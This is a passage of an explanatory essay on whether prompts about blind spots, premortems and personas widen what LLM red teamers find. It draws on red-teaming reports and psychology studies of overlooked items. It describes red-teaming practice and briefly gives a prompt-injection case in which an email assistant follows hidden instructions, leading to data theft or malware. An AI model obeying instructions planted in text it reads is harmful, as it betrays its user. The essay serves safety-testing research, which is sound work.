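# Does prompting red teamers about their own blind spots widen what they find?

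## What is a blind spot in red teaming, and which prompts are meant to reveal it?

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses before others do. It comes from military war-gaming, in which one group played the enemy and attacked its own side's plans, and computer security specialists later adopted it to test networks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces that history up to the practice's spread to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...".

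Red teamers tend to return to the kinds of failure they already know. A company can hire different testers or give them more time, but both cost money. It can also change a few sentences in the testers' instructions, for example by warning them that their list is incomplete or asking them to imagine that the product has already caused a disaster. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that rewriting instructions costs very little compared with building stronger attack software. It is an open question whether such a change makes a team find more kinds of failure or only more examples of the same kinds.

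### Who does the testing, and what they report

Red teamers may be a company's own employees or people from outside it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-house team at Microsoft that dates from 2018 and had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists subject experts, academic groups, specialist firms and members of the public competing for prizes. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports the work of 324 online crowdworkers hired by the AI company Anthropic, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

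AI models now do much of this work too. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models. It sends an input, observes the response and tries again. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined testing by human experts and external testers with more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI also used both human and automated testing for the later GPT-6 Astra, with new rounds by its latest automated attackers.

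A red teamer starts with an interface, a set of instructions and access to some version of the system, which may be an early model without safeguards or the finished product. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an exercise in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do and then try different strategies to make it do so. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. They found that engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and that instructions ranged from a single line to more than five hundred words. Instructions for people usually open with a goal and often add rules about what not to do, while those for AI agents tend to open with a role and often include a statement that no ethical limits apply to the agent.

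The reports testers submit are more uniform. According to Ahmad and colleagues, they usually include the input, the system's output, the category of the problem, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

### Many findings, or many kinds of finding

Each entry in such a report is a finding. A failure type is a class of findings that share a cause or a harm. The same cause can lead to different harms, which is why the Microsoft team records the two separately, as the "weakness" that made an attack possible and the "impact" that followed. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises emails. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them because it cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from the text it is reading. That one weakness could lead to stolen data or to malware on the user's computer. Anyone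 counting failure types therefore has to decide beforehand whether to sort by cause or by harm, since the totals will differ.

Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service chatbot that answers questions, looks up orders and issues small refunds. Two testers each make a hundred attempts to get it to fail. One discovers that the chatbot will refund an undamaged sofa if the customer tells a sad enough story, and gets fifty refunds with fifty stories. The other gets only ten findings, but each is of a different type, such as a refund without proof, a stranger's home address, an invented warranty or dangerous advice about a cleaning product. Suppose also that the chatbot has twenty types of failure in all, although nobody would know that number in real life.

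| | Yield (findings) | Attack success rate | Failure types found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 50 | 50% | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| Second tester | 10 | 10% | 10 of 20 | 50% |

Yield is the number of findings an exercise produces, including repeats. Coverage is the share of the system's failure types that the exercise finds at least once. The shop learns most of what it can from the first tester's first few refunds. The other forty or so may help engineers check a fix, but they reveal no new problem.

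Attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge, human or automated, counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour. By this measure, the first tester ranks far above the second. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses it and calls it a standard metric. Its popularity is fairly recent, as red teaming began as a qualitative search for weaknesses. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that success rates, now often used to summarise red teaming, are frequently a poor basis for deciding which system is safer or which attack method works better.

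An attacker that succeeds more often does not always try a wider variety of attacks. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compares AI models as automated intruders against one deliberately vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of its runs but never reused stolen login details from one service on another, so it could miss any attack that depends on doing so. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 56% of runs but took 98 different paths into the system in 100 attempts. Several paths may exploit the same weakness, so 98 paths do not amount to 98 types of failure. Still, someone mapping the system's weaknesses might well prefer GPT-4o-mini despite its lower success rate.

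The same caution applies to prompt diversity, meaning how much the prompts differ from one another in wording or meaning. High diversity doesn't guarantee good coverage, since the first tester's fifty sad stories could be very diverse. Low diversity is also common, and it is a bad sign for coverage. Some of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed warned that a large set of prompts can be redundant because many differ by only a few words.

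### Why searches bunch together

A blind spot in red teaming is a set of possible failures that a person or team does not look for and does not notice leaving out. For example, if nobody on a team has thought about customers who write in Turkish, the team has a blind spot, and readers of its final report will have no way to tell. A tester who skips the refund system because a colleague is handling it has left a gap on purpose and can say so, so it is not a blind spot.

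Habit accounts for some blind spots, since testers drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, as Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues observe in *STAR* (2024). A tester who wants results and has won a refund with a sad story has good reason to try another sad story, and sees no sign of weaknesses in the parts of the system they haven't tested.

Rewards can strengthen the habit. Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations. The task encouraged some variety, and a set of five typically covered five topics, but workers earned no more for an unusual topic than for a familiar one. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Their attacks may have varied, but any habits they had would dominate the collection.

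An AI attacker can narrow in the same way. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker rewarded only for success. By the end of training, it succeeded far more often, but its attempts at any given goal were more than a third less varied. A rising success rate can therefore hide a loss of variety. Tava did not train an attacker under a different reward for comparison, so the experiment can't show that the reward alone caused the narrowing. Tava also measured prompt diversity rather than coverage.

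Testers' backgrounds may also create blind spots. All 22 practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had a computer science background, and 19 of them worked only with single messages to a model, although real users hold conversations. This is more a shared habit than a true blind spot, because the interviewees themselves said that longer exchanges matter. Ganguli and colleagues may have found a true one when they compared their crowdworkers' attacks with an earlier exercise on DALL·E 2, an image generator. Experts in that exercise had raised copyright and trademark problems, which Ganguli and colleagues had neither uncovered nor considered in their crowdworker study. The two systems were different, so the testers' backgrounds may be only part of the reason.

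A whole profession can share a blind spot. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, matter for regulatory compliance or have already caused public controversy. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that teams that attack only the AI model will probably miss weaknesses in the databases and filters around it. In the furniture shop, a team that tests only the chat window may never check what the order system will reveal.

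### Four ways to ask for what is missing

The prompts discussed here are instructions to the red teamer, whether a person or an AI model, not the inputs the red teamer sends to the system. There are four kinds. Suppose the shop's team has already listed three worries (bad language, undeserved refunds and leaked addresses), and its manager wants to know what else could go wrong.

A **blind-spot prompt** tells red teamers that their list is incomplete, or asks them what they have overlooked. For example, a manager might write, "Your list leaves out at least one serious way this chatbot can fail. What have you not tried, and what have you assumed cannot go wrong?" The manager doesn't need to know what is missing. The prompt gives no hint about where to look, so any benefit has to come from the red teamers' own knowledge or their willingness to keep going after they would otherwise have stopped.

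In a **premortem**, people assume that a plan has already failed and explain why. Testers might be told, "It is six months after launch, and the shop has just shut the chatbot down because of the harm it did. Write the story of what happened." They then have to explain a serious failure rather than decide whether one is likely.

A **perspective-taking instruction** is a request to consider the system as another person would. For example, a tester might be told, "Think about this chatbot as a professional swindler would. Now think about it as a customer would who is trying to cancel a dead parent's order. What could go wrong in each case?" The example includes both an attacker and an ordinary customer because a tester who only thinks like a swindler is unlikely to notice how the chatbot treats the bereaved. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their team plays both adversaries and well-meaning users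 who run into failures by accident.

An **assigned persona** goes further by giving the red teamer a written description of a particular person whose point of view to adopt. For example, the red teamer might be told, "You are Marta, 71, a retired bus driver. You type slowly, in your second language, and you think the chatbot is a human clerk. Your new chair has a cracked leg. Contact the shop." Deng and colleagues write two kinds of persona for AI red teamers. Experts, such as a political strategist, have a profession and behavioural traits, while ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor, have fuller personal details, including religion, politics and wealth. The AI model is supposed to infer the person's likely tone, motive and pretext from the description. Automated red teamers commonly get much less detail than this. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions often cast an AI agent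 as some sort of "expert" with little explanation of what that means.

All four differ from a **category list**, which supplies content instead of asking for reflection. A list for the shop might read: "Test for privacy leaks, biased treatment, false statements about warranties, unsafe product advice and hidden instructions in uploaded files." Ahmad and colleagues give a long example for OpenAI's models, which covers areas such as cybersecurity, medicine, and bias and fairness, and pairs each with questions to get testers started. Such lists are useful and may well help a team find more failure types. But those extra findings come from the list writer's knowledge, and the list can't cover what its writer doesn't know. Safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, have the same limit. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure existing notions of harm and can't be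 relied on for new ones.

The distinction is less clear for personas. Deng and colleagues contrast a persona with a fixed grid of risk categories, because the persona's description leaves so much for the model to fill in. But Marta's second language is itself a hint. If testers playing Marta discover that the chatbot misreads imperfect English, it is hard to say whether taking her point of view helped them or the manager had told them where to look. An experiment could separate the two by giving another group only the instruction to test imperfect English.

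### What would count as a yes

If one of these prompts widens a search, a team that receives it should find more types of failure than a comparable team that puts in the same effort without it, and its findings should be no less severe or valid.

The count has to cover the distinct failure types found by the whole team. If ten testers each do a premortem and all imagine the same data leak, each may add something new to their own list, but the team gains only one failure type. A prompt could also help without raising any individual's total if it leads testers to look for different failures, so that their lists overlap less.

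Red teamers who get a blind-spot prompt should be compared with others who put in equal effort, because answering the prompt takes time, and people who spend an extra half hour looking will usually find something more. A fair comparison group would get the same half hour with a neutral instruction such as "please continue". For AI red teamers, equal effort means the same number of attempts or the same amount of computing.

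Checking findings for severity and validity guards against padding. Testers who hear that something is missing may feel obliged to produce it, and may report trivial problems, such as too many exclamation marks, or failures that nobody can reproduce. But these checks are difficult. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers re-rate a sample of attacks for success, agreement among the four raters of each attack, including its original author, was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no. If a study relies on one judge, that judge's leniency could easily make the search look wider than it was.

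Some evaluations of automated red teaming already measure these quantities separately. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time, severity, false positives and whether a failure recurs in independent trials. However, its coverage score is the number of threat categories reached out of six that the researchers chose beforehand. Such a score can show that a search has spread more evenly across known categories, but not that it has found a seventh. Counting the types of failure found avoids this limit, but calculating true coverage would also require an estimate of how many types remain unfound.

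## Why do people fail to notice what is missing from their own lists?

Whether a prompt can help depends on why testers leave things out. A tester who has forgotten a possible failure may only need a reminder, while one who has never heard of it needs information. Psychologists have studied such omissions since the 1970s by showing people incomplete lists, or asking them to write their own, and measuring how much they notice is missing. Their subjects were mostly students and professionals thinking about familiar topics such as cars and careers, so the results apply to AI red teaming only by analogy.

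### A car that won't start

The classic experiment used fault trees, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), call them essential for judging how complex systems fail. Engineers have drawn fault trees for nuclear waste stores, but their experiment used one for a car that won't start.

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many delays belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees that were missing three of the six named branches.

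*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of delays to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. When the first three branches are removed, "all other problems" should rise to 46.8%, the sum of all four shares. Students who saw that shorter tree gave it 14.0%.

| Group | Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it did receive |
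|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Garage mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see, even though the instructions warned everyone that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start. If readers of red-teaming reports behave the same way, a report that lists few types of failure will make the product look safer, whatever the reason for the short list.

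Experts made this error too. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people. They did give "all other problems" about half of what it was due, compared with less than a third for students with the same tree, but only 29 mechanics took part. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found the same kind of error among managers in the hospitality industry. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about a subject made a smaller error, but still made one.

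These experiments measured estimates, and estimating is different from searching. A mechanic who puts a low number on "all other problems" might still be able to name a dozen if asked. The layout of the tree also affects the estimates. Decisions and Designs, Incorporated's *Advanced Decision Technology Program* (1977), a progress report on the US defence research programme that supported this work, notes that a branch looked more important when the researchers split it in two. So part of the error may come from how people spread percentages over the branches they are shown.

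### Why the missing part seems small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the result. The first is availability. People judge something to be common if examples come easily to mind, and few examples come to mind for a branch that isn't there. The second is ambiguity, since people may disagree about where a cause belongs. A vandal cutting a battery cable, for example, could count as a battery problem or as mischief. The third is credibility, because people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

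The researchers varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and looked separately at which causes people could think of and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad source of error and ambiguity added to it, but credibility explained none of it. Since people erred mainly because of which causes came to mind, and not because they trusted the tree too much, a blind-spot prompt probably has to get testers to think of specific failures. Getting them to doubt the list is at best a first step.

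The phrase "all other problems" does little to help people think of what is missing, because it doesn't bring anything specific to mind the way "ignition" brings spark plugs to mind. In one of the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people asked for more reasons for a failure found the task harder, yet gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked for fewer. They seem to have taken the effort as a sign that little was missing. Further experiments found that people who knew little about the subject relied on this feeling of ease or difficulty, while more knowledgeable people relied on the reasons they had recalled. An inexperienced tester who struggles to think of another failure may therefore conclude that the system has hardly any left.

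People also tend to stop looking once they have an answer. Decisions and Designs, Incorporated describes experiments by Shaklee and Fischhoff on how people explain past events. Once participants had one sufficient cause, they thought other possible causes were less likely to have played a part. A tester who works out that a chatbot paid an undeserved refund because a user told it a sad story could stop there without checking whether the refund limit was also broken.

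### Goals that people forget they have

In the fault-tree experiments, people judged a list that someone else had written, but *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) asked people to write their own. Business students listed every objective that mattered to them in a decision such as choosing a business school. They then ticked every objective that applied to them on a master list of about 30, and matched the ticked items to what they had written. A ticked item with no match was an objective they cared about but had left out.

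In the first study, 62 MBA students ticked an average of 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of them. In the second, 70 executive MBA students had thought of 6.6 out of 14.3. The 28 students in the third study were about to choose a real summer internship, and they had a week to think, encouragement to consult other people and a reminder partway through. They still left out 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked.

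The internship students rated the objectives they had left out almost as important as those they had written down, with averages of 6.8 and 7.4 on a nine-point scale. In the second study, students ranked objectives a week later, and 35% had not written down the one they ranked first. Bond and colleagues report a similar pattern at the disk-drive maker Seagate, where Keeney asked 12 executives individually for their views to help set goals for a new software company.

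Bond and colleagues argue that the students were not simply lazy. If they had been, those who wrote the least should have recognised the most on the master list, and in the first study they did not. A more serious worry is that students may have ticked objectives just because they sounded sensible, in which case the master list created some of the goals it was supposed to reveal. As a check, the researchers slipped an extra objective, about mentoring other employees, into the internship students' final ratings. It scored only 2.9, so the students were not approving everything they saw. But they had never ticked that item, and the check can't show that all their ticks reflected goals they already held. On the other hand, students were generous when matching items, which would have made their original lists look more complete than they were. One counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as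 a match for making good networking contacts.

The students in these studies were listing their own wishes, so in principle they already had all the information they needed. A red teamer is listing the ways a chatbot can fail, which are facts about the chatbot that the red teamer may not know. These studies therefore don't show that red teamers could double their lists just by thinking harder.

### Too narrow or too shallow

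Two people can leave out the same number of items in different ways. Suppose one tester of the furniture shop's chatbot lists eight refund tricks and nothing about privacy or safety. This tester is thinking too narrowly and needs a push into new areas. Another, who lists one refund trick, one privacy leak and one safety problem and then stops, is thinking too shallowly and needs a push to continue.

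In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for evidence of narrow and shallow thinking before testing remedies. They had 94 students list what they wanted from a poster for their room, tick items on a longer list, and explain why they had missed so many. Of the 78 students who gave usable answers, 49% said they had thought too narrowly, 36% said they had not thought deeply enough, and 6% said they had been unable to put their objectives into words. People are not always good at explaining their own thinking, so these answers are suggestive at most.

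The researchers then reanalysed their 2008 data. They sorted each master list into four categories and, for each student, ranked the categories by how many objectives the student had come up with unaided. If categories made no difference, a student who thought of 40% of the relevant objectives overall should have thought of about 40% in each category. In the first study, students produced 2.60 objectives in their best-covered category, compared with an expected 1.84, and 0.58 in their worst-covered category, compared with an expected 1.36. The other two studies showed the same pattern, which Bond and colleagues took as a strong sign of narrow thinking.

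That conclusion looks too strong, because the researchers ranked the categories using the same counts they compared with chance. Even if a student picks objectives at random, some categories will contain more of them than others. If a student has 14 relevant objectives, divided four, four, three and three among the categories, and writes down six at random, the best-covered category will contain about 2.5 of the six on average and the worst-covered about 0.6. These numbers are very close to the published ones, so the published figures are weak evidence that students got stuck in a few categories.

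The evidence for shallow thinking is stronger. Even in their best-covered category, students missed a substantial share of the objectives they later ticked, and the ranking can't explain that. Classic memory research cited by Bond and colleagues gives a separate reason to suspect narrowness. People who learn words in a random order tend to recall them in groups of related words, and they recall more when given the category names. If testers remember failures the same way, one refund trick will easily lead them to another, but moving from refunds to privacy will take more effort.

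### Judging one's own search

People could make up for some of this if they knew when their thinking was lopsided, but psychologists have found that they are poor judges of it. *The Bias Blind Spot*, a 2002 paper by Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross, introduced that term for the failure to see one's own biases, which is different from a blind spot in a search. Participants rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. Some then read an explanation of how a bias might have affected their self-ratings, and most of them still insisted that the ratings were accurate.

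Pronin and Matthew Kugler later attributed part of this to introspection. We judge other people's bias by what they do, but look for our own by examining our thoughts, and biases usually work without our noticing. A tester asked whether their search was one-sided may look for an intention to be one-sided, find none, and honestly answer no. Having the tester count how many attempts went to each part of the system would probably be more useful.

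Teaching people about a bias doesn't necessarily help either. Decisions and Designs, Incorporated describes a study in which people overestimated the frequency of causes of death that get heavy news coverage. Telling them about availability bias in general terms did not make their estimates more accurate.

Professional red teamers show some of the same habits, at least in computer security. In *Exploratory Analysis of Decision-Making Biases of Professional Red Teamers*, Gutzwiller, Rheem and colleagues (2024) re-examined data from a two-day experiment with 139 professionals. They found extensive signs of confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and framing effects (making different choices depending on how a situation is worded or presented). An earlier analysis of a few red teamers who had described their thinking aloud found that some fixated on machines they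 had decided were especially vulnerable.

Fixation like this would plausibly narrow a search, but the evidence has limits. The two-day experiment tested ways of deceiving attackers, and the deception may have produced some of the biased behaviour. *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025) says that research in this area relies on small samples or after-the-fact analysis. The newer *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes red-team exercises in which researchers plant situations meant to trigger a particular bias, which makes it easier to tell what caused an attacker's behaviour. All of this research concerns people breaking into computer networks, and people probing a chatbot may make different mistakes.

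### Four causes of omission

An item can be missing from a red teamer's list for at least four reasons, and a prompt helps with some of them more than others.

**The tester knows about the missing item but doesn't think of it.** Bond and colleagues measured this kind of omission, since their students recognised the missing objectives as soon as they saw them. A prompt has a better chance of fixing this cause than any other. Bond and colleagues recount a memory experiment by Endel Tulving in which people who were stuck on a list of 36 words could recall more of them when asked to start again, without another look at the list. A tester who has read about chatbots leaking addresses may likewise need only a second attempt or a well-chosen question to think of it.

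**The tester doesn't know about it.** Someone who has never heard that a document can contain hidden instructions for an AI model is unlikely to test for them, even if a manager keeps asking what is missing. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the pesticide DDT, which came into wide use before scientists had considered its possible side effects. A prompt might still lead a tester to work out a new possibility from general knowledge, or to ask someone else, but a category list or a colleague from another field is a more direct remedy. The method Bond and colleagues used can't show how common this cause is, because it counts only what people recognise.

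**The tester knows about it but doesn't say so.** The 6% of poster buyers who couldn't put their objectives into words are a mild case. At work, a tester may keep quiet because an idea sounds silly, or because the problem is in a feature the manager is proud of. This tester knows about the problem, but the team may still have a blind spot if nobody else has thought of it. A prompt can help by making it normal to raise awkward possibilities, but it will help much less if the tester expects to be punished for raising them.

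**The tester lacks the tools to test it.** A tester with access only to the shop's chat window can suspect that the order system reveals too much but can't check. Others may be able to send only single messages when the failure they suspect takes a long conversation. A prompt can lead testers to report such suspicions as still needing testing, but confirming them takes more access, in the first case to the order system.

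## Does a warning that something is missing help people find it?

Forgetting something one already knows should be the easiest of the four causes of omission to fix with a prompt. In their 2010 paper on why people's lists are too short, Bond and colleagues also tested remedies in three experiments. The third comes closest to a controlled test of a blind-spot prompt, because it compared a plain request to check a list with a warning that the list was probably incomplete.

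### A warning and a second attempt

In that experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives that mattered to them in choosing a summer internship. The researchers then randomly gave each student one of six follow-up requests. One asked students to review their list and add anything they had missed. The other five began with a warning that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives on a first attempt, that the ones they leave out are just as important, and that most people can think of more without much extra effort. These five differed in how many objectives they asked for, and one also offered four headings, such as "tangible benefits", to consider in turn.

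| Request | Students who added anything | Average added, all students | Average added by those who added anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain review | 20.0% | 0.55 | 2.75 |
| Warning, add any | 87.7% | 2.77 | 3.16 |
| Warning, add at least three | 86.5% | 3.08 | 3.56 |
| Warning, add at least six | 94.0% | 3.90 | 4.15 |
| Warning, add at least nine | 86.7% | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Warning, add any, with four headings | 81.4% | 3.56 | 4.37 |

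Students who got the warning and an open request added five times as many objectives as those who got the plain review, mostly because more of them added anything at all. Four out of five students in the plain group added nothing, but the rest added nearly as many objectives per person as the warned students who added any. The warning therefore seems to have worked mainly by convincing people that it was worth searching again.

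Asking for a specific number helped further. Students listed about 0.3 more objectives for each extra one requested, so higher targets produced longer lists even though most students didn't reach them. Students asked for at least three more objectives averaged just over three, while those asked for nine averaged fewer than five. Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their list. The four headings made no clear difference once students had read the warning, since the gap between 3.56 and 2.77 could easily be due to chance.

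Students rated their later objectives about as important as their original ones (7.23 versus 7.28 on a nine-point scale), which suggests the additions weren't padding. But the warned students had just read that missing objectives are as important as listed ones, which may have influenced their ratings.

Two features of the experiment limit what a manager of red teamers can conclude from it. The warning combined several messages: the list is incomplete, the gaps matter, and more effort will pay off. The experiment can't show which of these worked, so a manager who writes only "something is missing" is using only part of what was tested. The groups also didn't have to spend equal time. A student who got the plain request could glance at the list and move on, while the warned students presumably kept thinking. The result shows that a warning can get people to put in effort they would otherwise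 skip, but not that they find more in the same amount of time.

### Longer lists that miss just as much

These figures measure yield, since they count everything students added. The students later compared their lists with a master list, but the published comparison of the six requests doesn't show how many objectives each group still missed. The paper's other two experiments give such figures, which are a reason for caution.

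In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed what they wanted from a dissertation topic. They wrote an average of 7.25 objectives unaided, then added 4.5 more when the next page offered five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating". But when they compared their lists with the master list, the additions covered only 2.9 objectives that their first attempt had missed. The other additions may have been rewordings, or objectives that the master list lacked. If the same proportion held for the internship students, about 1.8 of the 2.77 objectives they added after the warning would be new, but this is a rough guess because the students and the decision were different.

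The first experiment had no comparison group, and its students got headings and a second attempt together. The second experiment tested headings alone by giving everyone a single attempt. Its 158 usable participants were new MBA students who imagined they were still choosing a programme. Those given headings listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those given blank lines. But when they saw the master list, participants in both groups ticked an average of 7.9 relevant objectives they had left out.

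Bond and colleagues conclude that the headings made students more specific but no more complete. The same could easily happen in the furniture shop. Under the heading "privacy", a tester might write three separate entries saying that the chatbot reveals a customer's street, postcode and phone number, though these are probably one type of failure. Because headings alone did so little, the researchers tentatively credit part of the gain in the dissertation experiment to the second attempt.

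### Why examples can hide the rest

A third group in the MBA experiment was given four sample objectives at the top of the page. Their lists averaged 12.2 objectives, including the samples. The unaided students had thought of 2.24 of those four on average, so the researchers subtracted the other 1.76. That left about 10.45, which was not reliably more than the unaided group's 9.2. When the students given samples turned to the master list, they found an average of 10.8 relevant objectives they had missed, nearly three more than either of the other groups.

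People who see some items from a list often recall fewer of the remaining items than people who see none, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing. In experiments Norman Slamecka published in 1968, people reminded of half the words they had studied recalled fewer of the other half. *Self-paced part-list cuing* notes that researchers at first dismissed the effect as a quirk of experimental procedure, but it has since appeared in many settings. Category names, by contrast, usually help recall.

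*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews several explanations for how seeing some items from a list affects recall of the rest. The items shown may keep coming to mind and block the others, or they may disrupt the order in which a person would otherwise search their memory. They can also help by bringing back the context in which the person learned the list. The overall effect depends on which influence is stronger.

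This makes a list of known failures a risky prompt. Suppose the shop's manager writes, "Last month we found an undeserved refund, a leaked address and a rude reply. What else is there?" The manager wants testers to look for other problems, but the message makes these three the easiest to think of. Instructions for AI red teamers also often include examples. Cutting the list to one or two examples may not solve the problem, since *Deceitful hints*, a meta-analysis of part-list cueing experiments, found a medium-sized impairment that did not depend significantly on the number of reminders.

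Red teamers may suffer less from seeing examples. The same meta-analysis found a weaker effect when more time had passed between learning and recall, and an experienced tester may have learned about a type of failure years ago. The MBA samples were also unusually narrow, since three of the four concerned the reputation or ranking of the school and its staff, so a more varied set might have done less harm. An example can also teach a tester about a type of failure they had never heard of, such as instructions hidden in a document.

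Putting the steps in the right order can preserve most of that benefit. Bond and colleagues recommend that people consult a ready-made list only after thinking independently. They also recommend that group members think alone first, because hearing other people's ideas can pull them away from their own. Lehmer and Bäuml connect part-list cueing to collaborative inhibition, a similar finding that people who recall a list together tend to remember less than the same number of people who work alone and pool their answers. In the shop, each tester would write a list alone, then get the warning and a second attempt, and see last month's failures only after that.

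### Training doctors to distrust their first answer

Medicine is a harder test of general warnings, because a diagnosis can be right or wrong in a way that a personal objective can't. Medical teachers try to train doctors to watch for particular biases in their own reasoning and deliberately correct for them. These habits are called cognitive forcing strategies. One such bias is search satisficing, which means ending a search as soon as one answer turns up. A doctor who spots a broken bone on an X-ray and misses the dislocated joint beside it makes the same mistake as a tester who finds one refund trick and stops.

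Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias, with practice cases and feedback. Another 46 students had the same 90 minutes for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups diagnosed a set of test cases. In the cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the untrained students looked for a second one. In the cases where a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the correct, uncommon one. None of the differences was statistically significant.

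The study also included cases with only one correct diagnosis, to test whether training would make students search too much. It did not, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the untrained ones named a second diagnosis that did not exist. Both groups were at least as likely to name a second diagnosis when there was none as when there was one. Red teamers may likewise report failures that do not exist if a manager insists that more remain in a system that has few left.

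The trial is weaker evidence against a blind-spot prompt than its title suggests. The researchers did not assign students to groups at random, and they had too few untrained students to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 20 percentage points. More importantly, the trained students heard about the bias weeks before the test, whereas the internship students read their warning with an unfinished list in front of them. For a red-teaming manager, these results favour a reminder during the task over a training day beforehand. An earlier pilot by the same group tested students soon after the seminar and also found no effect, but it was small and lacked an adequate control group.

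Other medical evidence is sparse but consistent with this. BestBETs, a collection of short evidence reviews for emergency doctors, searched for trials of cognitive forcing and judged only 2 of 615 papers relevant. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (Norman, 2016), a broader review, concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce diagnostic errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits. Testers might likewise gain more from organising what they know about how chatbots fail than from being taught about tunnel vision.

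### When a hard search looks like a finished one

Asking people for many more ideas can also mislead them about how much is left to find. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an event was bound to happen once one knows that it did. The usual advice for reducing this bias is to think of ways things might have gone differently. Students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and learned that one side had won. Some then had to list two ways the other side could have won, and others had to list ten.

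Students asked for ten listed 6.73 on average, more than three times as many as those asked for two. But they gave the other side only a 24% chance of having won, while students who had listed two gave it 45%. Students who never learned the outcome put the chance at 55%. A second experiment found the same pattern and confirmed that students found it much harder to list ten. They seem to have reasoned that if other outcomes were so hard to think of, there couldn't be many. Schwarz (2007) reports that people who come up with many reasons to expect an event often do not consider it more likely than people who come up with a few.

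Here, as with the internship students, the large request produced more ideas, but it made students worse at judging what their ideas meant. A tester who is asked for nine more failures and struggles to find five may hand in a better list and also approve the chatbot with more confidence than before. Bond and colleagues don't report how complete the internship students thought their longer lists were, so their experiment can't rule this out.

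The wording of a warning might help. In a later pair of studies on the same bias, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* reports that the backfire disappeared, and tended to reverse, when people attributed their difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. By that logic, the claim that most people can find more "without too much extra effort" could do harm, because someone who finds the task hard may conclude that the list is complete. It might be safer to tell people that further failures are usually hard to think of even when many remain. Neither set of researchers compared these two wordings.

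### Telling people how to look

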